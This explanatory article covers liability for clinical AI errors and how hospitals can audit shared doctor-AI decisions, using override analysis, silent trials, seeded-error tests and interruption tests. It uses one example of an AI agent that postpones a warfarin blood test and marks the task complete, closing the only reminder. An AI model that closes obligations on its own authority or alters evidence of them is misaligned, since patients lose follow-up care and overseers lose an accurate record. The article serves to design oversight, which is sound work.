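Doctors who fear legal blame for departing from an AI's advice may avoid asking for it when they are least sure of themselves. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model, built by Dai and colleagues, of how physicians would use AI under the threat of a lawsuit. In the model, doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them, because consulting it in a difficult case and then departing from its advice exposes them to legal risk. The researchers had expected doctors to consult AI for a different view.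 If real doctors behave as the model predicts, they will use AI in the easy cases, where it adds least.

No one has shown that fear of liability changes doctors' treatment decisions. The experiments measured jurors' opinions, and the model's predictions of doctors' behaviour rest on assumptions. The closest evidence from practice is about how clinicians feel. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one English hospital trust. Clinicians felt that they would ultimately be liable for what happened to patients, even though they relied on AI-generated results and found some of the systems hard to interpret. A study of prescriptions and scans would be needed to test whether that fear affects treatment.

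### The doctors' proposal

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, published an issue brief calling for a new division of liability, with separate responsibilities for physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that doctors should not be left to protect patients from the technology's failures, because they do not control much of how it is built and installed (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's legal losses.

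In November, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

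The case for moving liability away from the doctor is strong when she could not have found the mistake. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check the information behind it. Making her pay would not prevent the next error, because she could do nothing differently. The hospital could test the data feed before switching the system on, and the developer could make the software show which results were missing.

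The case for shielding doctors who use a product as intended is weaker when the doctor could have found the mistake but didn't look. If the product's instructions require her to check each recommendation against the chart, signing without reading is not intended use, and she gets no protection. If they only tell her to review the output, the shield could protect her even if she reviewed it in name only. In Liu and Wu's small experiment, doctors seemed to become less accurate after learning that they shared responsibility equally with the developers. The evidence was weak, but it is a reason to test a shield before writing it into law.

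The AMA also has to reconcile its position on blame with its position on doctors' role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an August framework in which the AMA insisted that doctors remain central to patient care and that AI can't replace them. A profession that wants the final say can't refuse responsibility for every decision involving AI. But it can reasonably ask not to be held responsible for the parts it never controlled, and the AMA's examples seem to ask for only that.

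A shield for doctors would be dangerous if developers also escaped liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. If a state adopted the AMA's shield but let such agreements stand, both the developer and the doctor could avoid liability. Legislators would then have created a responsibility gap, even for predictable software. The AMA's demands for insurance and for vendors to take responsibility therefore have to come with the shield.

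Doctors may already have another defence, which is to argue in court that their employer was responsible. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), they could cite guidance on how organisations should use AI, issued by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. But the hospital may be no better able than the doctor to see how the software works.

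### Making the developer pay

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the maker of an AI system. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Under these rules, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, or pay less because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from that other party afterwards. A developer can also be liable for a defect introduced after the sale by an update under its control.

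Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

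None of this has been tried on a clinical AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on the market after that date. Older software stays under rules from 1985. The EU also withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims.

Even a product liability rule that is generous to patients requires a defect. Suppose a company says that its software misses 5% of brain bleeds, and independent tests confirm this. A patient whose bleed it misses cannot easily argue that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The company may owe the patient nothing, and a doctor who read the scan with reasonable care may owe nothing either.

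### Keeping the doctor answerable

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz (2026), a legal scholar at Oxford, would keep clinicians legally accountable for decisions but ask more of the institutions around them. She starts from the English law of negligence, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, provided that this opinion has a logical basis. The test is whether the choice was reasonable, so a bad outcome alone does not make a doctor negligent.

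Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to use or rely on an AI that is more accurate than she is on average only if her institution has endorsed it and she has enough information to judge its output. A doctor therefore does not breach her duty merely by disagreeing with such an AI, and a hospital that installs an unexplained score could not blame her for failing to defer to it.

Berz would also have courts look at who controlled the evidence. If a hospital or developer failed to keep or disclose information about how the AI reached its result, the court could draw conclusions against it. Otherwise the party that made the system hard to understand would benefit from that difficulty.

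Under this approach, a doctor who overruled the AI is judged on whether she had good reasons at the time, which is the right test. The experiments suggest that lay jurors struggle to separate that question from whether the AI turned out to be right. English negligence cases rarely involve a jury, which should reduce this problem, but the German physicians also thought less of a doctor who rejected standard advice. To win a claim, a patient would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.

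The table compares how the three approaches would probably treat three mishaps involving an AI that a hospital requires its radiologists to use.

| What went wrong | AMA | EU directive | Berz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI relied on an old result that the doctor could not see | Developer, and the hospital for requiring the tool | Developer, if this counts as a defect | Probably not the doctor; the court may hold missing records against whoever controlled them |
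| The AI was right, but the doctor dismissed its alarm without looking | Doctor | No claim against the developer, because the product worked | Doctor |
| The AI made one of its expected mistakes, and the doctor took reasonable care | Developer, and perhaps the hospital | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody |

The approaches differ least in the second row, where the doctor had real authority and failed to use it. The third row is the closest ordinary medical practice comes to Matthias's gap. The gap arises here because laws based on fault or defects give no grounds for holding anyone liable when everyone has behaved reasonably. The AI's unpredictability is not the cause, since everyone knew it would miss about one bleed in 20.

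The AMA would make the developer pay anyway. The company that makes IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, has similarly agreed to cover harm from its software's diagnoses, but that software works without a doctor interpreting the image. A developer whose product only advises doctors would be insuring decisions it doesn't fully control, and it would pass the cost on in its prices. New Zealand instead has a public scheme that compensates people for many injuries caused by treatment, regardless of who was at fault, so a patient there would not have to prove that the doctor or the AI was to blame.

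Compensation is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense. A family may also want to know why the hospital chose that software, who decided that missing one bleed in 20 was acceptable and whether anything will change. The radiologist can explain how she read the scan, but only the people who bought and configured the system can answer those questions.

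## Auditing a shared decision

The people who bought and configured a system can answer a family's questions only if they kept records that explain their choices. An audit checks those records against what happens on the ward, ideally before anyone comes to harm. It has five steps:

1. Map who holds each decision right, from choosing the software's settings to switching it off.
2. Log the doctor's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision, the time she spent and the outcome.
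3. Test whether reviewers can change a wrong result.
4. Compare each party's power over the decision with what that party has to answer for.
5. Correct any mismatch, then test again.

A hospital might use software to recommend whether to admit emergency patients or send them home. A doctor makes every final decision, so the software's formal role is only to advise.

### Checking what the software may do

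An auditor first needs a written statement of everyone's rights, which she can then check for accuracy. For the software, that statement is the automation scope of practice. Liu and Liu propose that each hospital also keep an autonomy safety case, in which it explains why it thinks the software's permissions are justified. This document links the permissions to evidence from that deployment and to the remaining risks.

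For the admissions software, the scope of practice might allow recommendations for adults with a full set of vital signs, exclude pregnant patients, and forbid the software from discharging anyone. The safety case might contain the results of a local trial, a measurement of how often doctors catch the software's mistakes, a list of the kinds of patients for whom it performs poorly, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

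To check the scope of practice, the auditor can enter a fictitious pregnant patient in a test copy of the system and see whether a recommendation appears. Checking the safety case takes more judgement, because she has to decide whether its evidence still applies. If the local trial used last year's version, or each doctor now sees twice as many patients, the software may still be within its permission even though the evidence that justified that permission no longer applies.

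*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four tiers for the scope-of-practice record.

| Tier | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI supplies information or options, and a physician decides | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dose |
| 1 | The AI drafts or summarises, and a clinician checks the result | Summary of past laboratory results |
| 2 | The AI analyses, and a clinician accepts, changes or rejects the result before anyone acts | Warning about a drug interaction |
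| 3 | The AI starts predefined steps within the hospital's rules | Scheduling a follow-up visit |

Tier 0 holds the riskiest tasks, so it does not correspond to A0, which covers software that only displays information. A task's tier is also meant to change with the circumstances, becoming more restrictive in cases such as when the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete. An auditor could check whether the restriction took effect for 20 unstable patients from last month.

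Some rights may turn out to belong to nobody. For example, someone had to choose the risk score above which the software recommends admission. If the vendor supplied a default and the hospital never discussed it, neither may be prepared to defend that choice. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls this an "unclaimed decision", a consequential choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public.

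The same two researchers proposed the scope of practice, the safety case, the tiers and the unclaimed decision, working with a third researcher on one of them. The proposals are sensible, but no hospital trial has yet shown that keeping these records makes patients safer.

### What to log

The log should let someone who was absent reconstruct the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever the output materially affects care. It warns against documenting everything defensively, which would make the useful entries hard to find and take time away from patients.

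Of the entries an audit needs, hospitals are most likely to lack the doctor's first judgement, made before she sees the software's advice. Without it, an auditor can see that the doctor and the software agreed but can't tell whether she changed her mind, and so can't identify cases where the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one. Recording a first judgement for every patient would slow the department down, but recording it for one patient in 20, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate how often the advice changes decisions.

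Recorded times are hard to interpret. In the trial of automated calls to patients awaiting a procedure, the researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes preparing each patient, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses reported for usual care. El Arab and colleagues point out that the 8.9-minute estimate came from the times at which nurses signed successive reports. The calculation left out gaps of 40 minutes or more, some of which may have been lunch breaks and others time spent on difficult patients. The trial also had no comparison group of nurses providing usual care over the same period.

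Software that manages a patient for weeks also needs a record of what remains to be done. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests. She is travelling when a test is due, so an AI agent postpones it, tells her that her last result was fine and marks the task as complete. Each action follows the protocol, but closing the task may have deleted the only reminder. The paper proposes a ledger that lists every outstanding obligation with a deadline and a named owner. The entry for the blood test would stay open until someone had reviewed a result that belonged to the right patient. The agent could not close the entry on its own authority, and access controls would stop it from altering the evidence.

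### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Once a hospital has a log, the easiest figure to calculate is the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that doctors reject. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* both list it among the things to monitor after installation. The override rate alone is a poor measure of oversight, because a fall from 5% to 2% could mean that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped reading the recommendations before accepting them.

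Two reviewers can override the same software at the same rate and have opposite effects on patients. Suppose each reviews the same 1,000 admission decisions, and the software is wrong in 50. Each decision has only two options, so an override always corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with an error. The last column shows the average result of overriding one recommendation in 20 at random.

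| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Software's errors left in place | 10 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 | 95 |

The software alone makes 50 errors. Reviewer A cuts them to 20, while Reviewer B raises them to 90 and does barely better than chance. A dashboard that showed only the override rate would rank the two reviewers equally.

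The arithmetic also suggests a better check:

*errors after review = AI's errors − wrong outputs overridden + right outputs overridden*

The auditor therefore needs to examine only the 50 cases a reviewer overrode to learn whether she helped. If more than half of her overrides were right, she reduced the number of errors. This shortcut works only when there are two options, because with more she might replace one wrong answer with another. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If Reviewer B's five good overrides kept heart-attack patients in hospital, and her 45 bad ones each kept a healthy person there overnight, the hospital might still prefer her to no reviewer.

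Examining overrides does not show how many errors a reviewer missed. Reviewer A accepted 950 recommendations, ten of which were wrong. If the auditor checked 100 of the accepted recommendations at random, she would expect to find about one error, too few to learn much about how carefully Reviewer A reads.

Even deciding whether an override was right can be difficult. If a doctor admits a patient against the software's advice and the patient does well, the admission may have saved him, or he may have been fine at home. Two experienced clinicians could judge the case from the information available at the time, without knowing which choice was the doctor's and which was the software's. They should also review some cases in which the doctor accepted the recommendation, so that they can't assume every case involved a disagreement. An English NHS trust studied disagreements between clinicians and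 fracture-detection software while introducing it. According to *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, the lessons went into a checklist for later projects, though the trust's own early use of the checklist is not independent validation.

### Running the software without showing it

A hospital can first run the software without showing doctors its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. The hospital logs each recommendation and later compares it with the patient's outcome or another reference standard. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, recommends a silent study before live use and then a comparison of clinicians working with and without the AI.

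A silent trial measures the doctors and the software separately on the same patients, which gives the hospital two baselines for judging the combination. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the doctors make 70 errors unaided and the software makes 50. If doctors who use the software make 60 errors, they do better than they did unaided but worse than the software alone. Most published experiments lack one of these baselines.

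The silent trial cannot show how doctors will react to the advice. It also raises an ethical problem if the software detects a heart attack that the doctor has missed and nobody is looking at the screen. The hospital should decide beforehand whether someone outside the treating team will check the most urgent recommendations. If that person intervenes, the trial will measure the doctors' unaided performance less accurately, but preventing a death matters more.

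Baselines go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a system's performance can change even if nobody modifies it, because the patients, the equipment or the way staff code diagnoses may change. Average accuracy can also hide a local failure, since software that works well across a hospital group may be getting worse at the one site that has bought a new scanner.

### Planting known errors

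A seeded error is a known mistake that an auditor places among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airports have used the method for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the system then displays a message that the threat was a test. Managers learn how often screeners find weapons without waiting for real ones, which are rare.

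Missing a test image of a weapon at an airport does no harm because the weapon was never in the bag, but false advice planted to test a doctor could lead the doctor to send home a patient with a heart attack. A hospital should therefore not attach false advice to a real patient unless something reliably stops anyone from acting on it. Even with such a safeguard, the test would take doctors' time away from sick people, and doctors who learned that some of the advice was deliberately wrong might start to distrust good advice.

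The safer method uses past cases with known outcomes, in a separate copy of the records system. The errors can come from the silent trial, so that doctors face mistakes the software has made rather than ones an auditor imagined. The hospital should tell staff that it runs such tests and what it will do with the results. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do on a busy night, so the test is likely to overstate how well they catch errors.

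Suppose the auditor mixes 60 wrong recommendations with 240 right ones, and the doctors catch 45 of the 60. The right ones are necessary because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. The catch rate is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

*centre = (45 + 1.92) ÷ (60 + 3.84) = 73.5%*

*margin = 1.96 × √(45 × 15 ÷ 60 + 0.96) ÷ (60 + 3.84) = 10.7 percentage points*

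The 95% interval for the share of errors the doctors catch runs from about 63% to 84%. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the doctors would probably miss 12 or 13 of them, but could plausibly miss anywhere from 8 to 19. Testing four times as many errors would halve the interval, to about 69% to 80%. At five minutes a case, the original test takes 25 hours of doctors' time, and the larger one would take 100.

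The auditor could save time by including fewer correct recommendations, but errors would then be even more common in the test than in real work. They already make up 20% of test cases, compared with 5% of real ones. People generally find rare things harder to spot, which is another reason to treat 75% as optimistic.

The doctors also wrongly overrode three of the 240 correct recommendations. At that rate they would add about 12 errors in 1,000 real cases, for a total of about 24. That is well below the 50 errors from the software alone and the 70 from unaided doctors, so the review is worth having.

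The average may hide a problem. Suppose half the tests were on day shifts, where doctors caught 27 of 30 errors, and half on night shifts, where they caught 18 of 30. The intervals are wide (74% to 97% by day and 42% to 75% at night), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing individual doctors would be much less reliable. If ten doctors each saw six errors, one who caught all six might be no better than one who caught four. The results are therefore more useful for improving rotas than for disciplining individual doctors.

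### Testing the route to the reviewer

Human reviewers can correct only the responses they see. El Arab and colleagues describe a trial of a hospital reception chatbot that was supposed to alert a nurse whenever it was uncertain. The trial's researchers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses. The chatbot had flagged 34 of them (85%) but did not prompt a nurse to check the other six. If nurses corrected 75% of the responses they saw, the arrangement would correct only about 64% overall (0.85 × 0.75). An auditor who tested nurses by showing them every error would therefore overestimate how well the arrangement protects patients.

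An agent that acts over several weeks needs an interruption test, in which the auditor stops it partway through a simulated case and asks a clinician to take over. In the warfarin example, the clinician would have to find out that the blood test was still outstanding, arrange it and accept responsibility for following it up. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance* treats acknowledging an alert as not enough, because a clinician can click on a message without learning what the agent has already done. It also recommends testing what happens when the messaging system fails.

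A record of completed tasks is no substitute for such tests. In a benchmark the paper cites, AI agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, but their scores for triage quality ranged from 32% to 88%.

Review times can help explain a poor result. The auditor should look at the whole distribution, because an average can mislead. If doctors spend five seconds on 80% of recommendations and 280 seconds on the rest, the average is one minute. But if opening the patient's chart takes 20 seconds, nobody opened it in 80% of reviews. A short time does not always mean a nominal review, since the doctor may have examined the patient before sitting down at the screen. A long time may only mean that somebody called the doctor away. The auditor should therefore watch a few shifts before drawing conclusions from review times.

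Software that acts without prior approval may leave no overrides or review times to analyse. *Generating Real-World Evidence* suggests using the cases that the software passes to staff and reviewing selected actions afterwards. Some of those actions should be chosen at random, because auditors cannot tell from the escalated cases which others should have been escalated.

### Matching power to accountability

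The auditor can now compare the map of formal rights with the test results. The table shows what she might find at the hospital with the admissions software.

| Decision | Who has the right | Who controls it in practice | Who answers for it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the score for recommending admission | Hospital committee | Vendor, whose default nobody changed | Nobody | Committee tests the setting and signs for it |
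| Sending a patient home by day | Emergency doctor | Emergency doctor | Emergency doctor | None needed |
| Sending a patient home at night | Emergency doctor | Software, in many cases | Emergency doctor | Second doctor at night |
| Switching the software off | IT manager | Nobody at night, when the manager is off duty | Head of emergency care | Senior doctor on duty gets the right and the means |

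The night shift is an example of accountability-authority asymmetry. The doctor is accountable for every patient she sends home, but she misses two in five of the software's errors, perhaps because she has too many patients.

The hospital can correct the mismatch by giving the doctor more power or by moving the accountability elsewhere. *Enhancing Physician Resilience* proposes sharing accountability in proportion to operational control. Physicians would answer for their judgement of the individual case, the hospital for local testing and monitoring, and the developer for the model's design, updates and known limitations. On that principle, the hospital should answer for the errors that its night rota makes likely. But changing who answers won't protect the next patient unless the hospital also changes the rota. Asking the doctor to tick a box that says she has read the chart would fix neither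 the mismatch nor the risk to patients.

Switching the software off at night would probably lead to more errors. If doctors caught 60% of the software's 50 errors in 1,000 cases, they would miss 20 and add about 12 of their own. The total of about 32 is fewer than half the 70 errors they made unaided in the silent trial. An arrangement can be unfair to the doctor and still be better for patients than the alternative, so the auditor should report accuracy and accountability separately.

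She should also trace at least one real mistake from beginning to end. Using Bovens's definition of accountability, she can ask who explained the mistake, to whom, and what that person or body could do about it. She can then ask whether anyone told the patient and whether the hospital changed anything. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in how institutions assign and carry out these responsibilities. A hospital has such a gap if it cannot say who would telephone the patient. The paper's proposed framework includes incident investigation, communication with patients and routes to redress.

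### What reviews of practice find

Published research gives hospitals few examples to follow. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, compared accountability arrangements, or tested how staff respond to an incident. Only four of the 28 reports they included covered live or prospectively assessed work with patients, and none of the four tracked deaths or illness, or systematically collected data on adverse events.

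In several of the other reports, nurses or other experts rated the AI's answers afterwards. Such ratings can show that an answer was wrong, but not that a nurse on duty would have had the time and means to stop it. The review covers nursing and closely related work, and its researchers did not formally grade the quality of each study, so it is better evidence of what is missing than of how well any system works.

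Clinicians may also have a smaller role once software is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

Yesil's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. A study may not report continuing oversight because it ended before the software had been running for long, or because the arrangements seemed too routine to describe. The 12 studies also cover only a small sample of the hospitals that use AI. But a hospital looking for a proven method of oversight to copy would not find one in them, and nobody seems to have tested whether a full audit of the kind described here makes care safer.

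### Who audits, and with what power

A hospital's own committee has the best access and can act fastest, because it can suspend the software the same day. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says that such a committee should approve the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the measures to monitor and the route for reporting incidents. It also recommends a named clinical owner and a record of the installed version that does not depend on the vendor. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, from the New South Wales health service's Agency for Clinical Innovation, adds a registry that lists every AI tool with its version, responsible parties, authorised users and date of last review. A hospital could start with this registry, because it needs to know which AI tools it has before it can audit them.

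An internal committee is a weaker auditor if it is judging its own purchase. For the same reason, Fama and Jensen argue for separating those who start a project from those who monitor it. The committee that approved the admissions software, and perhaps promised savings from it, should not be the only body that decides whether it works.

Developers know things that hospitals don't, such as what changed in an update and which errors other customers have reported. They also have a commercial reason to describe their product favourably. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises hospitals to settle data access, auditability and update policies when they buy a system. Hospitals have much less bargaining power after the purchase. A contract could, for example, entitle the hospital to run a silent trial of each new version before doctors see the output.

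Regulators can compel a company to act, but they mostly examine products rather than how a particular ward uses them. In Australia, manufacturers must give the national regulator information and samples on request, and companies that sell devices there must report adverse events and comply with recalls. The regulator can open a review at any time, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *How are AI models approved for use in health care?*. These powers would not reveal a staffing problem at one hospital, such as too few doctors at night.

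A regulator's approval is also limited evidence that a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde found a registered prospective trial for only 34 of them, and a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three. Such a search can miss trials that do not name the device clearly, and some devices, such as those that sharpen an image, may not need a trial of survival. Even so, a hospital usually cannot rely on the regulator's file for the outcome evidence in its safety case.

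The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance asks hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor its quality after installation and report safety events confidentially. It is voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it. An accreditor could give an audit much more force by asking during an inspection to see the results of a seeded-error test.

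*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes a cheaper way to bring in an outsider. It sets three minimum conditions that an auditor can check: people can find out that the hospital uses the AI, those affected had a say before the hospital finalized the terms of its use, and a named person outside the team that installed it can demand a review when a preset trigger occurs. The paper treats repeated overrides as a possible warning sign, but not as a measure of the system's legitimacy. It also suggests that smaller hospitals share regional resources instead of each forming its own committee.

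For the admissions software, a catch rate below 70% on any shift could trigger a review, and the named person could be a patient-safety officer who does not report to the head of emergency care. The night shift's 60% would have triggered one. With only 30 planted errors, a shift would sometimes fall below 70% by chance, but a needless review would take a few days of staff time, and the hospital could then repeat the test with more cases.
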